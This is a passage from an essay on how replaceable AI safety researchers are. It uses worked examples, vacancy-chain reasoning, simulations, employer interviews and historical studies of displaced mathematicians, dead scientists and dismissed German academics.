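The unused fellowship places are the best evidence that suitable people are scarce. These programmes had already decided how many fellows they could take, so a shortage of places can't explain why they took fewer. Another applicant who met their standard would probably have filled an empty place without displacing anyone. Hiring managers' comments to BlueDot also suggest that suitable people are scarce. The number of applications is much weaker evidence of competition, because AI tools have made it easy to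 apply. One recruiter described applicants who, on a call, could not discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

Employers may be setting the standard in the wrong place. Even good selection methods predict performance only loosely, so some of the people employers reject would have done well. Ana is still no easier to replace, because what happens if she declines depends on whom the laboratory believes to be suitable. But persuading a cautious employer to try more of the candidates it is unsure about could add as much research as finding another researcher like Ana.

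Some evidence also suggests that places are scarce. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Not all of them would have been good enough to hire, since another organisation found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, but at least one of the 20 could probably have done the job. Organisations also lack senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they can't always take on another person even when they can afford the salary.

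Long vacancies are poor evidence for either explanation. A hiring process that takes eight months keeps a post open for eight months no matter how many good people apply. If Ana withdrew at the end, the laboratory would already have assessed Ben and could offer him the job the next day. A hiring round that ended without a hire would be far better evidence that the post might stay empty.

Both explanations can be true at different stages of a career. If Ana joined a fellowship with spare places, she would add a fellow. If she then competed with 2,000 other fellows for a few junior posts, she would displace somebody by getting one. 80,000 Hours described the reverse for British doctors, who add no doctors by entering medical school, where places are fixed, but may each add about half a doctor by staying in medicine after they qualify.

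For a junior research post, a shortage of places seems the more likely explanation. So many people complete selective fellowships each year that a laboratory should usually find someone it considers suitable. A shortage of suitable people is more plausible for posts that require leading work with little supervision. If Ana's laboratory has recently ended hiring rounds without making an offer, p is probably high. If it has hired two people after advertising one post, it may be using a threshold, and she might not be displacing Ben.

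### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union sent many able researchers into a field with a nearly fixed number of posts. Soviet mathematicians had been largely cut off from the West for decades and had specialised in different subjects. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 336 who settled in the United States, alongside 29,392 mathematicians already active there. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for the Americans.

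The number of posts barely rose in response. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in mathematics departments that award PhDs went from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the leading departments. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12% in 1991. Federal funding for university research in mathematics declined slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all refused.

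Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet research with those whose work did not. Output fell sharply among those with the most overlap. That group published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with the 5,100 or so predicted from their earlier careers. The next table compares the whole field's output with two predictions of its output without the newcomers. The prediction for 1992–1999 extends each person's publishing record from before 1992. The one for 1992–2008 uses data from the whole period and removes the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet work.

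| Papers per year (rounded) | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the newcomers | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by the existing Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by the newcomers | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,245 | 7,831 |
| Actual total minus prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference in the last row is statistically significant. Borjas and Doran concluded that the newcomers' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, with no sign of a large increase in the total.

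But their figures do not show that displacement was complete. They estimate that the Americans lost about 607 papers a year over 1992–1999, more than the newcomers contributed, but only about 149 a year over 1992–2008, a third of what the newcomers contributed. The margin of error for the longer period includes both complete displacement and none. The effect on individual careers is clearer. Younger mathematicians were about ten percentage points more likely to change institutions if their department later hired a Soviet newcomer, while older ones were no more likely to. Those who moved tended to go to institutions that published much less.

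Competition for jobs was only part of the explanation, because mathematicians also compete for journal space and the attention of leading researchers. Borjas and Doran found larger losses both in countries where more newcomers had settled and in countries where mathematicians published more in the same journals as foreigners. Extra posts might therefore have prevented only some of the losses. Safety researchers also compete for readers, so even if a laboratory created a new post for Ana, her work might not add its full value to the field.

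Many of the Soviet mathematicians were established experts who competed with people at the start of their careers, whereas Ana and Ben are at a similar level. AI safety has also been growing, while American mathematics had a nearly constant number of posts and flat funding. But Ana adds a researcher only if her willingness to work leads someone to create a post, or to fill one that would have stayed empty. If funders decide in advance how many people each laboratory can employ, she would take a place that Ben could have had, even if the field doubled in size within a year.

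## What happens to the candidate who is displaced?

If Ana accepts the post, Ben has to look elsewhere. He may get a post at another safety group ahead of someone who would have produced 80 units a year, and that person may then take a third post from somebody else. The single comparison counts only the first replacement. Finding Ana's full impact requires following the others until nobody else's work changes.

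### Vacancy chains

Sociologists call a series of moves like this a vacancy chain, an idea Harrison White developed in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), a study of how people move between posts in organisations. When a senior employee retires, a colleague may take the post and leave their own for somebody else to fill. This continues until someone from outside takes the last empty post, or until the employer abolishes it or shares out its duties.

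Later researchers found the same pattern in housing and among hermit crabs, which live in shells left behind by other species. When a large empty shell turns up, crabs may line up beside it in order of size. Once a crab of the right size takes it, each of the others moves into the shell its larger neighbour has just left.

These chains depend on people who already hold posts, because only they leave vacancies behind. But the chain in a career decision doesn't require anyone to leave a job, because it is a comparison between two possible outcomes. If Ben has just finished a fellowship, he leaves no post vacant by joining the laboratory, but the post he would otherwise have taken at another group goes to the next candidate.

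In his 2012 thesis, Todd applied this kind of replacement chain to the ethics of choosing a career. His Simple Analysis makes only the single comparison and leaves out the later replacements, which he called the Iteration Effect. His Sophisticated Analysis includes the impact of every step.

The early careers advice left out most of this. In 80,000 Hours' 2015 correction, Todd explained that the full implications of counterfactual thinking had been hard to spell out. The organisation could either let people keep counting their direct impact or give them a better concept in a simplified form that sometimes misled them. By then, he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability.

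### Adding up the steps

Suppose the field has three equally important posts and four candidates. Ana would produce 100 units a year in any of the posts, Ben 90, Cara 80 and Dan 70. Employers agree on this ranking, and anyone without a post produces nothing.

| Post | If Ana joins the field | If Ana stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Ana, 100 | Ben, 90 | 10 |
| Second group | Ben, 90 | Cara, 80 | 10 |
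| Third group | Cara, 80 | Dan, 70 | 10 |
| Total | 270 | 240 | 30 |

Ana's absence moves everyone else up one place and costs the field 30 units. The laboratory loses only 10 of them. The other 20 disappear from groups that she may never have thought of joining. Written out, the sum is:

(100 − 90) + (90 − 80) + (80 − 70) = 100 − 70 = 30

Ben's and Cara's outputs are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. That leaves Ana's output minus the output of Dan, who gets the last post if Ana stays out. Dan's output is the replacement level, the output of the person who only just gets a job in the field.

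The single comparison gives Ana, Ben and Cara 10 units each, since each is 10 units better than the next candidate. The full sum gives them 30, 20 and 10. Someone who used the single comparison would conclude that losing Ana, the best researcher, would harm the field no more than losing Cara, who barely got in.

The difference can be larger when there are more posts. With 100 applicants, a correlation of 0.4 between scores and performance, and a log standard deviation of 1, Ben would produce about 87 units to Ana's 100, so comparing only the two of them gives a difference of 13. Now suppose ten groups each have one equally important post and rank the same applicants by the same scores. If Ana stayed out, the eleventh applicant would get the last post and produce about 60 units, so Ana would add about 40.

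Posts are rarely equally important, though. Suppose a researcher at the second group can get only half as much useful work done as at the laboratory, and a researcher at the third group only a fifth as much. Each step then has to be multiplied by the importance of the post:

1 × (100 − 90) + 0.5 × (90 − 80) + 0.2 × (80 − 70) = 17

Subtracting Dan's 70 from Ana's 100 would now overestimate her impact, because most of the loss is in posts that matter less. The same subtraction can also underestimate her impact, since candidates may prefer a famous laboratory to small groups whose work is more valuable. If work at the other two groups were worth twice as much, Ana's impact would be 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, including 40 from groups where she never worked.

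The ranking may also differ between employers. Ben might suit the second group better than the laboratory, in which case losing to Ana could improve his work.

### When Ben starts something new

Ben might not displace anyone. Suppose that, after the laboratory turns him down, he starts a project worth 60 units a year that nobody else would have done. If Ana had declined, he would have produced 90 units at the laboratory and the project would not exist. Her impact is then:

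100 + 60 − 90 = 70

This is seven times the figure from the single comparison, although Ben is just as good a researcher as before. The sum follows the same rule as in the three-post example. When posts are equally important, Ana's impact is her output, minus the output of the last person who gains a place if she stays out, plus whatever that person produces if she joins. In the three-post example that person was Dan, whose work outside the field was worth nothing. If he would do 20 units of useful research in his spare time, Ana's impact would rise from 30 to 50.

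All these figures assume that Ana herself would do nothing useful if she declined. Anything she would do has to be subtracted as well.

Counting all 60 units also assumes that Ben's project doesn't displace other work. If a funder with a fixed budget pays for it, another project may lose its grant. If that other project would have been worth 50 units, Ben's adds only 10, and Ana's impact falls to 20.

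In the 2020 conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, Todd argued that the two main sources of a person's impact balance each other. If nobody else could do the job, the person who takes it adds the full benefit of their work. If somebody else certainly would have done it, that person is now free to do something else, so the world gains a whole extra worker there. Without this second effect, he argued, adding talented people to a problem would achieve very little, which is clearly false.

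Koehler replied with an extreme case. If there were only a hundred opportunities for great work, the person who took the hundredth would not free anyone else to do great work. Todd agreed that this would make people more replaceable. He added that a displaced person can nearly always earn to give, even in a moderately paid job, which sets a lower limit on their impact. But if Ben's donations were worth 5 units a year, Ana's impact would still be only 15.

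Ben's aims therefore affect both his useful output at the laboratory and what he is likely to do if rejected. If he would spend half his time there on unimportant questions, his useful output would be 45 units, and Ana would produce 55 more. But someone with those aims may not look for other safety work after a rejection, so the 55 could be her whole impact. If Ben shares her aims, she would produce only 10 more than he would, but he is much more likely to do the work worth 60 if rejected, which would bring her total impact to 70. Todd concluded that, other things being equal, it is better to take jobs that altruists would otherwise have to do.

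However, altruists disagree about what matters. Suppose Ben leaves AI safety for another cause, and Ana thinks work on that cause is worth a tenth as much. By her standards, his 60 units are worth 6 and her impact is 16. One analysis suggested that if 10% of people in effective altruism put the same cause first as Ana does, she might value the work of someone far down the chain at about a tenth of its value to that person, or somewhat more where their priorities overlap. A commenter objected that people who apply for the same job probably have next-best options closer to each other's priorities. This is a good reason to apply a small discount to Ben, who wanted a job in AI safety, and a larger one to people several steps down the chain.

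### Following the chain through the whole economy

Dan also goes somewhere when he fails to get a safety post. He might become a software engineer and take a job that someone else would have had. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, tried to follow this process through the whole labour market. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, set out a sequence of analyses that he hoped became less naive:

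1. Look at the direct consequences of the job.
2. Someone else would do the job otherwise, so ignore its direct consequences. Count the salary, which a replacement would spend differently, and any part of the job that a replacement would do differently.
3. One more willing worker slightly lowers pay, so employers create slightly more of the job. Use supply and demand to estimate how much more.
4. In most industries, workers move easily to other jobs when pay falls. The total amount of work therefore barely changes, and the money matters most again.
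5. Each displaced worker displaces another, and nobody can trace all the effects. Assume instead that the economy uses its workers roughly efficiently. One more worker then adds the most productive work that nobody was doing, whichever job that worker personally takes.
6. Workers differ in what they value as well as in their skills. Someone who chooses a job for altruistic reasons slightly changes what the labour force as a whole is willing to do.

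The fifth step has the strange result that Ana's choice between safety research and software engineering would make no difference. Whichever she chose, others would shift until the extra worker ended up in the most productive job still open. Christiano adjusted this in two ways. First, governments and philanthropists pay for some work that has little commercial value, so an extra worker adds whatever work is best rewarded. Second, workers have different skills, so an extra researcher adds research rather than, say, surgery.

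Ana could still change the outcome by choosing which of her two skills to use, unless other people have the same two skills and don't mind which they use. Those people would switch to the skill she didn't choose, cancelling the effect of her choice. Christiano thought such people very probably exist in a large economy.

In his sixth step, Christiano explains why Ana's choice still matters. Suppose some programmers become willing to work on safety for $30,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere. Safety groups can then employ more people with the same budget, and fewer people write commercial software. A single altruist such as Ana has the same kind of effect on a much smaller scale, by changing the weight that the labour force gives to safety compared with pay. Christiano thought the same applied to donations, which shift what people are willing to pay for. He suggested comparing careers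 with donations by asking which of these shifts matters more.

He thought the analysis failed for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs no one else would consider. No one else is close to taking or leaving those jobs, so no one else moves to offset their choice. He wrote that the analysis might work again if people with different values could trade directly, although the result would depend on how they bargained.

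Christiano did not know whether the later steps were reasonable, and he asked people who understood economics better to examine them. The fifth step is the hardest to apply to AI safety because it depends on pay and employment adjusting until workers are in roughly their most productive jobs. Funders often decide in advance how many safety posts there will be. The sixth step gives the direction of Ana's effect on the labour market but no method for calculating its size. She can estimate the three-post sum, at least roughly, because it covers only posts in a field she knows.

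### Testing the shortcuts in a simulation

Few people can list everyone who would move if they changed jobs, so they need a shortcut, such as subtracting the replacement level. The idea comes from baseball, where analysts estimate how many more games a team wins with a given player than with the substitute it would otherwise call up.

An example from hockey shows why the choice of shortcut matters. Suppose a team can sign a left winger or a right winger, each worth 100 points. Its current left wingers range from 20 to 95 points, and its right wingers from 60 to 70. Comparing each newcomer with the team's best player in the same position favours the right winger, by 30 points to 5. But the newcomer pushes the others down, and the worst player loses his place. Comparing each newcomer with that player favours the left winger, by 80 to 40. The true gains are smaller than 80 and 40 because the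 players who move down get less time on the ice, like researchers who move to less important posts.

One writer on effective altruism tested the shortcuts with computer simulations. Each run created two fields, each with its own people and jobs. Each person had a level of talent, and each job had a multiplier for how much it allowed a person to achieve. Both followed lognormal distributions. The most talented person got the job with the highest multiplier, the second most talented got the next, and so on. A person's output was their talent times their job's multiplier, and people without jobs produced nothing.

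The program then picked one employed person at random from each field to represent a single individual's prospects in the two fields. It calculated which field this individual should join under four views: direct impact, the single comparison, the replacement view (output minus the replacement level) and a full calculation, which compares everyone's output with and without the individual.

Each view made this choice 10,000 times in each of four scenarios. The table shows how often it chose Field A.

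| Field A compared with Field B | Direct impact | Single comparison | Replacement view | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: 1,000 people and 100 jobs each | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Same size, but people in A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 200 people and 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

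The single comparison did badly when one field was ten times the size of the other. The larger field came out ahead only 26% of the time, compared with 49% under the full calculation. In a small field, the next person in the ranking tends to be much worse, so the loss from a single replacement looks large. In a large field, there is nearly always someone almost as good, but replacing that person starts a longer chain of small losses. A researcher who relied on the single comparison would favor small fields without good reason.

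Estimates based on direct impact overrated fields with more talented people or more competition for jobs. Those based on the replacement view were within four percentage points of the full calculation in every scenario.

The table shows that the single comparison and the full calculation disagreed in at least 23% of the runs with unequal fields. It can't show how often the replacement view was right, because two methods with similar percentages could have chosen Field A in different runs. The program also drew a person's talent in each field separately, whereas someone who is good at machine learning research is probably good at related work too.

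The author also noted that the code might contain errors, that talent might not be lognormal, and that the model ignored delays, hiring mistakes and changes in the number of jobs. It was also unclear whom to include in the field. Ana's replacement level could be the weakest researcher in AI safety, in machine learning or in effective altruism as a whole, and each would give a different answer. The author gave only a 15% chance that people trying to do good would have noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view.

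The author also worried that the replacement view had no mathematical proof. The three-post sum proves it when the posts are equally important, their number is fixed and all employers share the same ranking. Otherwise it is only an approximation, and the 17 and 50 units in the examples with unequal posts show how inaccurate it can be.

### When the chain stops

A chain adds to Ana's impact only while displaced people keep doing useful work. If Ben left the field after losing to her, Cara and Dan would fill the other two posts whether or not Ana joined. The total would be 250 units with her and 240 without, so her impact would be 10 again. The result for that year would be the same if he stayed unemployed. If each displaced person had a 50% chance of staying and taking the next post, her expected impact would be 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5.

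Ben's departure could also hurt the field later. If he leaves for good, he won't be available when another post opens, and a future employer may have to hire someone worse.

Delays can raise or lower Ana's impact. If Ben took six months to start his project worth 60 units a year, he would complete only 30 units in the first year, and Ana's impact that year would be 40 instead of 70. But moves would also take time if Ana declined. If Ben already worked at the second group and Cara at the third, and each employer took a month to fill its vacancy, one post or another would be empty for three months, until Dan started work. The field would lose a quarter of Dan's annual output, or 17.5 units, and Ana's impact in the first year would rise from 30 to 47.5.

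Colleagues may make up some of this loss. *Replaceability*, a 2012 blog post, describes a surgeon who retires at 47. Her colleagues take on extra operations until the hospital finds a new surgeon. Researchers on a shared project could cover for a missing colleague in the same way, but probably not if the project depends on that colleague's expertise.

### How long are real chains?

In the wider labour market, *Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2020) found that German employers classified 56% of their vacancies as attempts to replace workers who had quit. Most of the rest were new jobs. The pattern is similar in the US, where *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) found that many establishments report no net change in employment, often for years at a time, even though many of their workers quit.

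*Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019), an earlier version of the German study, reports that in West German establishments with at least 50 employees, one extra worker quitting was associated with between 0.74 and 1.0 extra hires, nearly all in the same year. Jäger and colleagues found fewer in small firms, with 0.4 hires in the first year after an unexpected death. Larger employers may find it easier to replace people, and a worker who quits often gives notice.

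Schoefer and Mercan also estimated that one vacancy leads to 0.88 more on average, making the average chain 1.88 vacancies long. They calculated this with a model that combines the German survey with rates of job-finding and quitting in the United States, rather than by tracing real chains.

A vacancy chain continues when someone who already has a job fills the vacancy, and it ends when an unemployed person does. If unemployed people fill a share s of vacancies, the average chain contains 1/s vacancies. In the model, s is about 52%, which gives 1.92 vacancies per chain. Accounting for jobs that disappear lowers this to 1.88. When the model also accounts for employers creating fewer new jobs in response, an extra vacancy leads to a total of only about 1.37 vacancies.

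If a chain contained 1.88 posts and each replacement made a difference of 10 units, Ana's impact would be about 19. This estimate assumes that every post in the chain is in safety research, and many wouldn't be. Ben might come to the laboratory from a software company, where his departure would have no effect on safety.

The estimate may also end chains too early. Schoefer and Mercan quote the economist Robert Hall, who criticised an older model in which a chain ended once an unemployed person found work. Hall argued that if the unemployment rate stays the same, someone else must lose a job to balance that move, so the chain continues. Schoefer and Mercan avoid this problem by letting extra vacancies increase total employment. In Ana's case, the newcomer who fills the last post might otherwise have found another safety job. If so, that job now goes to someone else, and the loss spreads further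 than a count of vacancies would suggest.

### Where would Ben go?

National averages can't show what a rejected safety researcher would do. The American mathematicians who changed institutions after Soviet mathematicians arrived are a closer comparison. They stayed in the profession, but tended to move to institutions where they were less likely to do their best work.

*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes applicants to high-impact nonprofits who see few other ways to help. They feel unsuited to academia and don't want to earn to give, usually because they want colleagues who are also motivated to do good. That leaves nonprofits, and hundreds of others have reached the same conclusion. An applicant who is rejected will probably try next for a similar job with similar competition. The chain of displacement may continue for several steps, but it creates no new work and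 ends when someone gives up.

In 2020, Todd wrote that effective altruism's own nonprofits did not have quite enough jobs for all the committed members who were aiming to work at one. In a survey of the movement's most engaged members, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people, about 76% said they had that aim. But he also thought a motivated person could do valuable work at a university, in government or at an ordinary foundation, all of which have their own money. If Ben persuaded a university to pay him for safety research instead of work on an unrelated subject, he would add to the safety field without using that field's limited funds.

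A strong runner-up may have better options than most rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy hired only five of the 12 researchers it tried out for several months, and Koehler and colleagues discussed this as a sign that few people met its standard. The other seven had done well enough to get a long trial and left with experience another employer could value. If Ben was in a similar position, he might soon find a job elsewhere.

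For a junior post in 2026, Ben will probably compete with many other people who have completed fellowships. If the number of posts is fixed, somebody at the end of the chain will leave for work outside AI safety. If the posts are also similar, Ana's impact is close to her output minus the replacement level. Her impact would be closer to the 70 units if Ben were experienced and could raise new money to start his own project. Ana may be able to learn which case applies from the laboratory, which might know whether its runner-up already works in the field or has another offer.

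## Are senior researchers harder to replace?

Ana and Ben compete for an existing post. The number of such posts depends partly on money, but it can also depend on who already works at the laboratory. A junior researcher needs somebody to suggest problems, question results and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and an experienced researcher can do this for only a few people at a time. A laboratory with money but no spare supervisor can't take on Ben, however good he is, unless it hires another supervisor.

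### One supervisor and three junior posts

Suppose Ana's laboratory can supervise only one junior researcher, and she has taken that post. The laboratory now offers a job to Elena, a senior researcher. Working alone, Elena would produce 100 units of research a year. If she also supervised, her own research would fall to 60 units, but the laboratory could open three more posts for Ben, Cara and Dan, who would produce 90, 80 and 70 units, or 240 in total.

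The team's 300 units overstate what Elena adds, because the juniors would do something else without her. Suppose Ben would run his own project worth 60 units, Cara would do 20 units of research alongside another job, and Dan would leave safety work. Elena's impact is then:

60 + 240 − 80 = 220

By supervising, she gives up 40 units of her own research and adds 160 to the juniors' output. Supervising more juniors helps only up to a point. Suppose she took on a fourth who could produce 60 units with proper supervision, but dividing her attention further cut every junior's output by a quarter. The juniors' total would fall from 240 units to 225.

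The amount to subtract is smaller if the juniors would otherwise have worked in other groups, because those groups can hire replacements. If Ben would have produced 80 units in another group, and that group instead hires a newcomer who produces 70, it loses only 10 units.

The 220 units also depend on nobody else being able to supervise. Suppose the runner-up for Elena's job is Farid, who would otherwise do no safety research. He would produce 50 units of his own, and each junior would produce 10 fewer under him than under her. His team would produce 260 units, which is 40 fewer than Elena's, and only 10 of those 40 come from her own research. The table shows how her impact changes with this and two other assumptions.

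| Situation | Calculation | Elena's impact |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory finds no other supervisor | 60 + 240 − 80 | 220 |
| There is a 50% chance that it would hire Farid | 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 40 | 130 |
| The new salaries use money that would have paid for 50 units of other work | 220 − 50 | 170 |
| Elena leaves work worth 170 units at another safety group, and nobody takes it over | 220 − 170 | 50 |

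The situation in the last row is common, since most experienced safety researchers already work somewhere in the field. A laboratory that fills a shortage by recruiting one of them may leave another group with the same shortage.

A supervisor who decides what the team works on affects all 300 units. If Elena chose a direction that made the team's work 20% more valuable, she would add 60 units, as much as all her own research. But if someone else would have proposed the same direction a year later, she would add those 60 units only once.

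Senior researchers also help others get hired. An employer who trusts Elena's judgement learns a lot from her reference for someone she has worked with. With 100 applicants and a log standard deviation of output of 1, as in the earlier hiring calculations, raising the correlation between the employer's assessment and later performance from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the expected output of the person hired by about half. The field gains less than the employer does, because another group might have hired the same person.

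### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the mentoring programme mentioned earlier, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organisations, and most of the discussion was about technical safety work.

Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even where there was money for more staff, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors well, so many organisations hired only people who needed very little supervision. This makes it hard for promising newcomers to get the experience that employers ask for.

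Employers who can't risk a bad hire rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a colleague they trust. One complaint was that ordinary academic references are of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. Some employers found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

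Employers found research taste the hardest skill to develop. MATS Research uses the term to mean the ability to recognise promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. At the time, most technical teams wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. MATS Research thought training people to set new agendas might do more for the field.

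Some larger organisations had enough supervision and could have grown, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. At such an organisation, Elena might take a place that Ben could have had, without making room for any new juniors. If Ben then ran his own project, Elena's impact would be 70 units, the same as Ana's in that situation.

AI companies also have senior posts in production, where engineers build safety measures into commercial models without making the models worse at other tasks. MATS Research found that companies fill these posts largely from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems. A company may therefore be able to replace a senior production engineer fairly quickly, although it loses the replacement's previous work.

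The study summarises impressions from conversations and rarely reports how many interviewees held a view. MATS Research chose the organisations, and one person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into the field. A reader who asked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, though its main categories still seemed sound.

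The shortages that BlueDot and 80,000 Hours described are consistent with these interviews, but their accounts also rely largely on reports from people in the field and may draw on some of the same employers. None of the three sources measures what happens when a group gains or loses a supervisor. Economists have measured this in older sciences by studying the effects of deaths and dismissals unrelated to how the research was going.

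### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. The scientists had an average of 47 coauthors on medical school faculties. The economists matched 5,064 of these coauthors with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthor was still alive, and compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

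After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The decline was smaller but still statistically significant when the economists excluded papers written with the dead scientist. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output had not recovered by the end of the study. If 47 coauthors each lose 5% to 8% of their output, the total loss is roughly the output of two to four coauthors, in addition to the loss of the dead scientist's own future work.

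Coauthors whose research was close to the dead scientist's lost more than those who worked on other subjects. Coauthors did no worse if the dead scientist had sat on panels that award government grants, or had been unusually well connected to other leading researchers, so the loss did not seem to come from reduced access to money or contacts. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, reached a similar result with a measure based on publications and citations. Collaborators produced significantly less high-quality work only if they were intellectually close to the scientist who died.

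These coauthors were established academics, many of whom ran their own laboratories, and on average they had last written a paper with the dead scientist nine years earlier. The estimate therefore leaves out most of what a supervisor does for current students and junior staff. About 8% of the coauthors had trained under the scientist who died, and they did not lose more than the others. But they all had faculty posts by then, so they probably no longer needed close supervision.

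### Why a field can gain from a loss

The coauthors' losses do not show that their whole field suffered. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Of these, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness, and for most of the others the cause was unclear. They used a program that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked, then compared these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had not died. They excluded the leading scientist's own papers from the count.

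Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The 8.6% rise applies to far more papers, since collaborators had written only about 11% of each field's output. In a field with 100 papers, these changes would reduce the collaborators' papers from 11 to about 9 and increase everyone else's from 89 to about 97.

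Nearly all the growth came from papers that became highly cited. The table covers papers by people who had never worked with the dead scientist, grouped by how their citation counts compare with those of all papers published in the same year.

| Long-run citations | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
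| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

The people who wrote the extra papers were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. Growth was about 13% in the fields of the most cited scientists and about 4% in the rest, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a dominant figure. There was little sign that the scientists had deliberately kept anyone out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on grant panels and three others had edited journals. The remaining collaborators may have kept outsiders away in some fields, since growth was weaker where more of them held influential positions.

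The collaborators lost a source of ideas, and outsiders found the field easier to enter. A senior researcher can therefore be irreplaceable to close colleagues but not to the field, because other people with different ideas may do equally useful work. If a laboratory loses Elena, it might never find anyone to continue her agenda, but the field could still benefit if her reputation had discouraged others from trying a better one.

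Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders did not publish more in total after entering the new field. In the example with 100 papers, their eight or so extra papers must therefore have replaced papers on other subjects. Science as a whole still lost about two papers by collaborators, along with everything the dead scientist would have written. The outsiders' new papers may have been better than the ones they gave up, but the study does not show whether they were.

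In AI safety, how much the outsiders add to the field depends largely on what they worked on before. If they came from another branch of safety research, one branch would gain what another lost. If they came from an unrelated part of machine learning, nearly all their work on safety would be an addition. The pattern may also be weaker in a young field, where fewer people are established enough to deter newcomers.

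### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, and universities across Germany dismissed staff at once. Some departments lost more than half of their scientists, while others lost none. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but no physicists. Because the losses were uneven, researchers can compare departments that lost people with departments that did not.

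Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980. Between 1933 and 1940, the departments lost 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians to dismissals, including 11 past or future Nobel laureates. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while Allied bombing that destroyed 10% of its facilities reduced output by only about 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980.

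Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist. Waldinger estimated that the dismissals led the affected departments to publish 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, although the dismissed scientists themselves published only 1,181. Some of the remaining loss occurred because the departments were smaller, but a key reason was that later recruits were weaker. According to the published version, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), eminent scientists mattered so much because they attracted other successful ones.

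German and Austrian departments suffered these losses, but science as a whole probably lost much less. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found university posts abroad. Strong recruits who avoided a weakened department could also do good research elsewhere. Similarly, a laboratory that loses Elena may also lose applicants who would have joined to work with her, but the field keeps most of their work if they join another safety group.

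The effect on students is closer to the supervision that MATS Research's interviewees described. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used records of everyone who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Universities dismissed about 18% of their mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934 and could not fill most of the vacancies immediately, so the quality of some departments fell sharply while their students were still there. He measured quality by how often other mathematicians cited the professors' work.

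A fall of one standard deviation in quality made a student about 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. Times Higher Education reported that the students who suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors. Losing a good supervisor can therefore affect junior researchers for decades. Elena's 220 units cover only one year, so they may be too low if her juniors become better researchers for life.

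*Peer effects in science* (2011) reported that the dismissals had no effect on the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, even when they had lost very eminent local colleagues. This fits the American evidence reasonably well, since coauthors there suffered most when they worked on the same subject as the scientist who died. Eminent researchers seem to help their students and people working on closely related problems much more than they help other colleagues in the same building.

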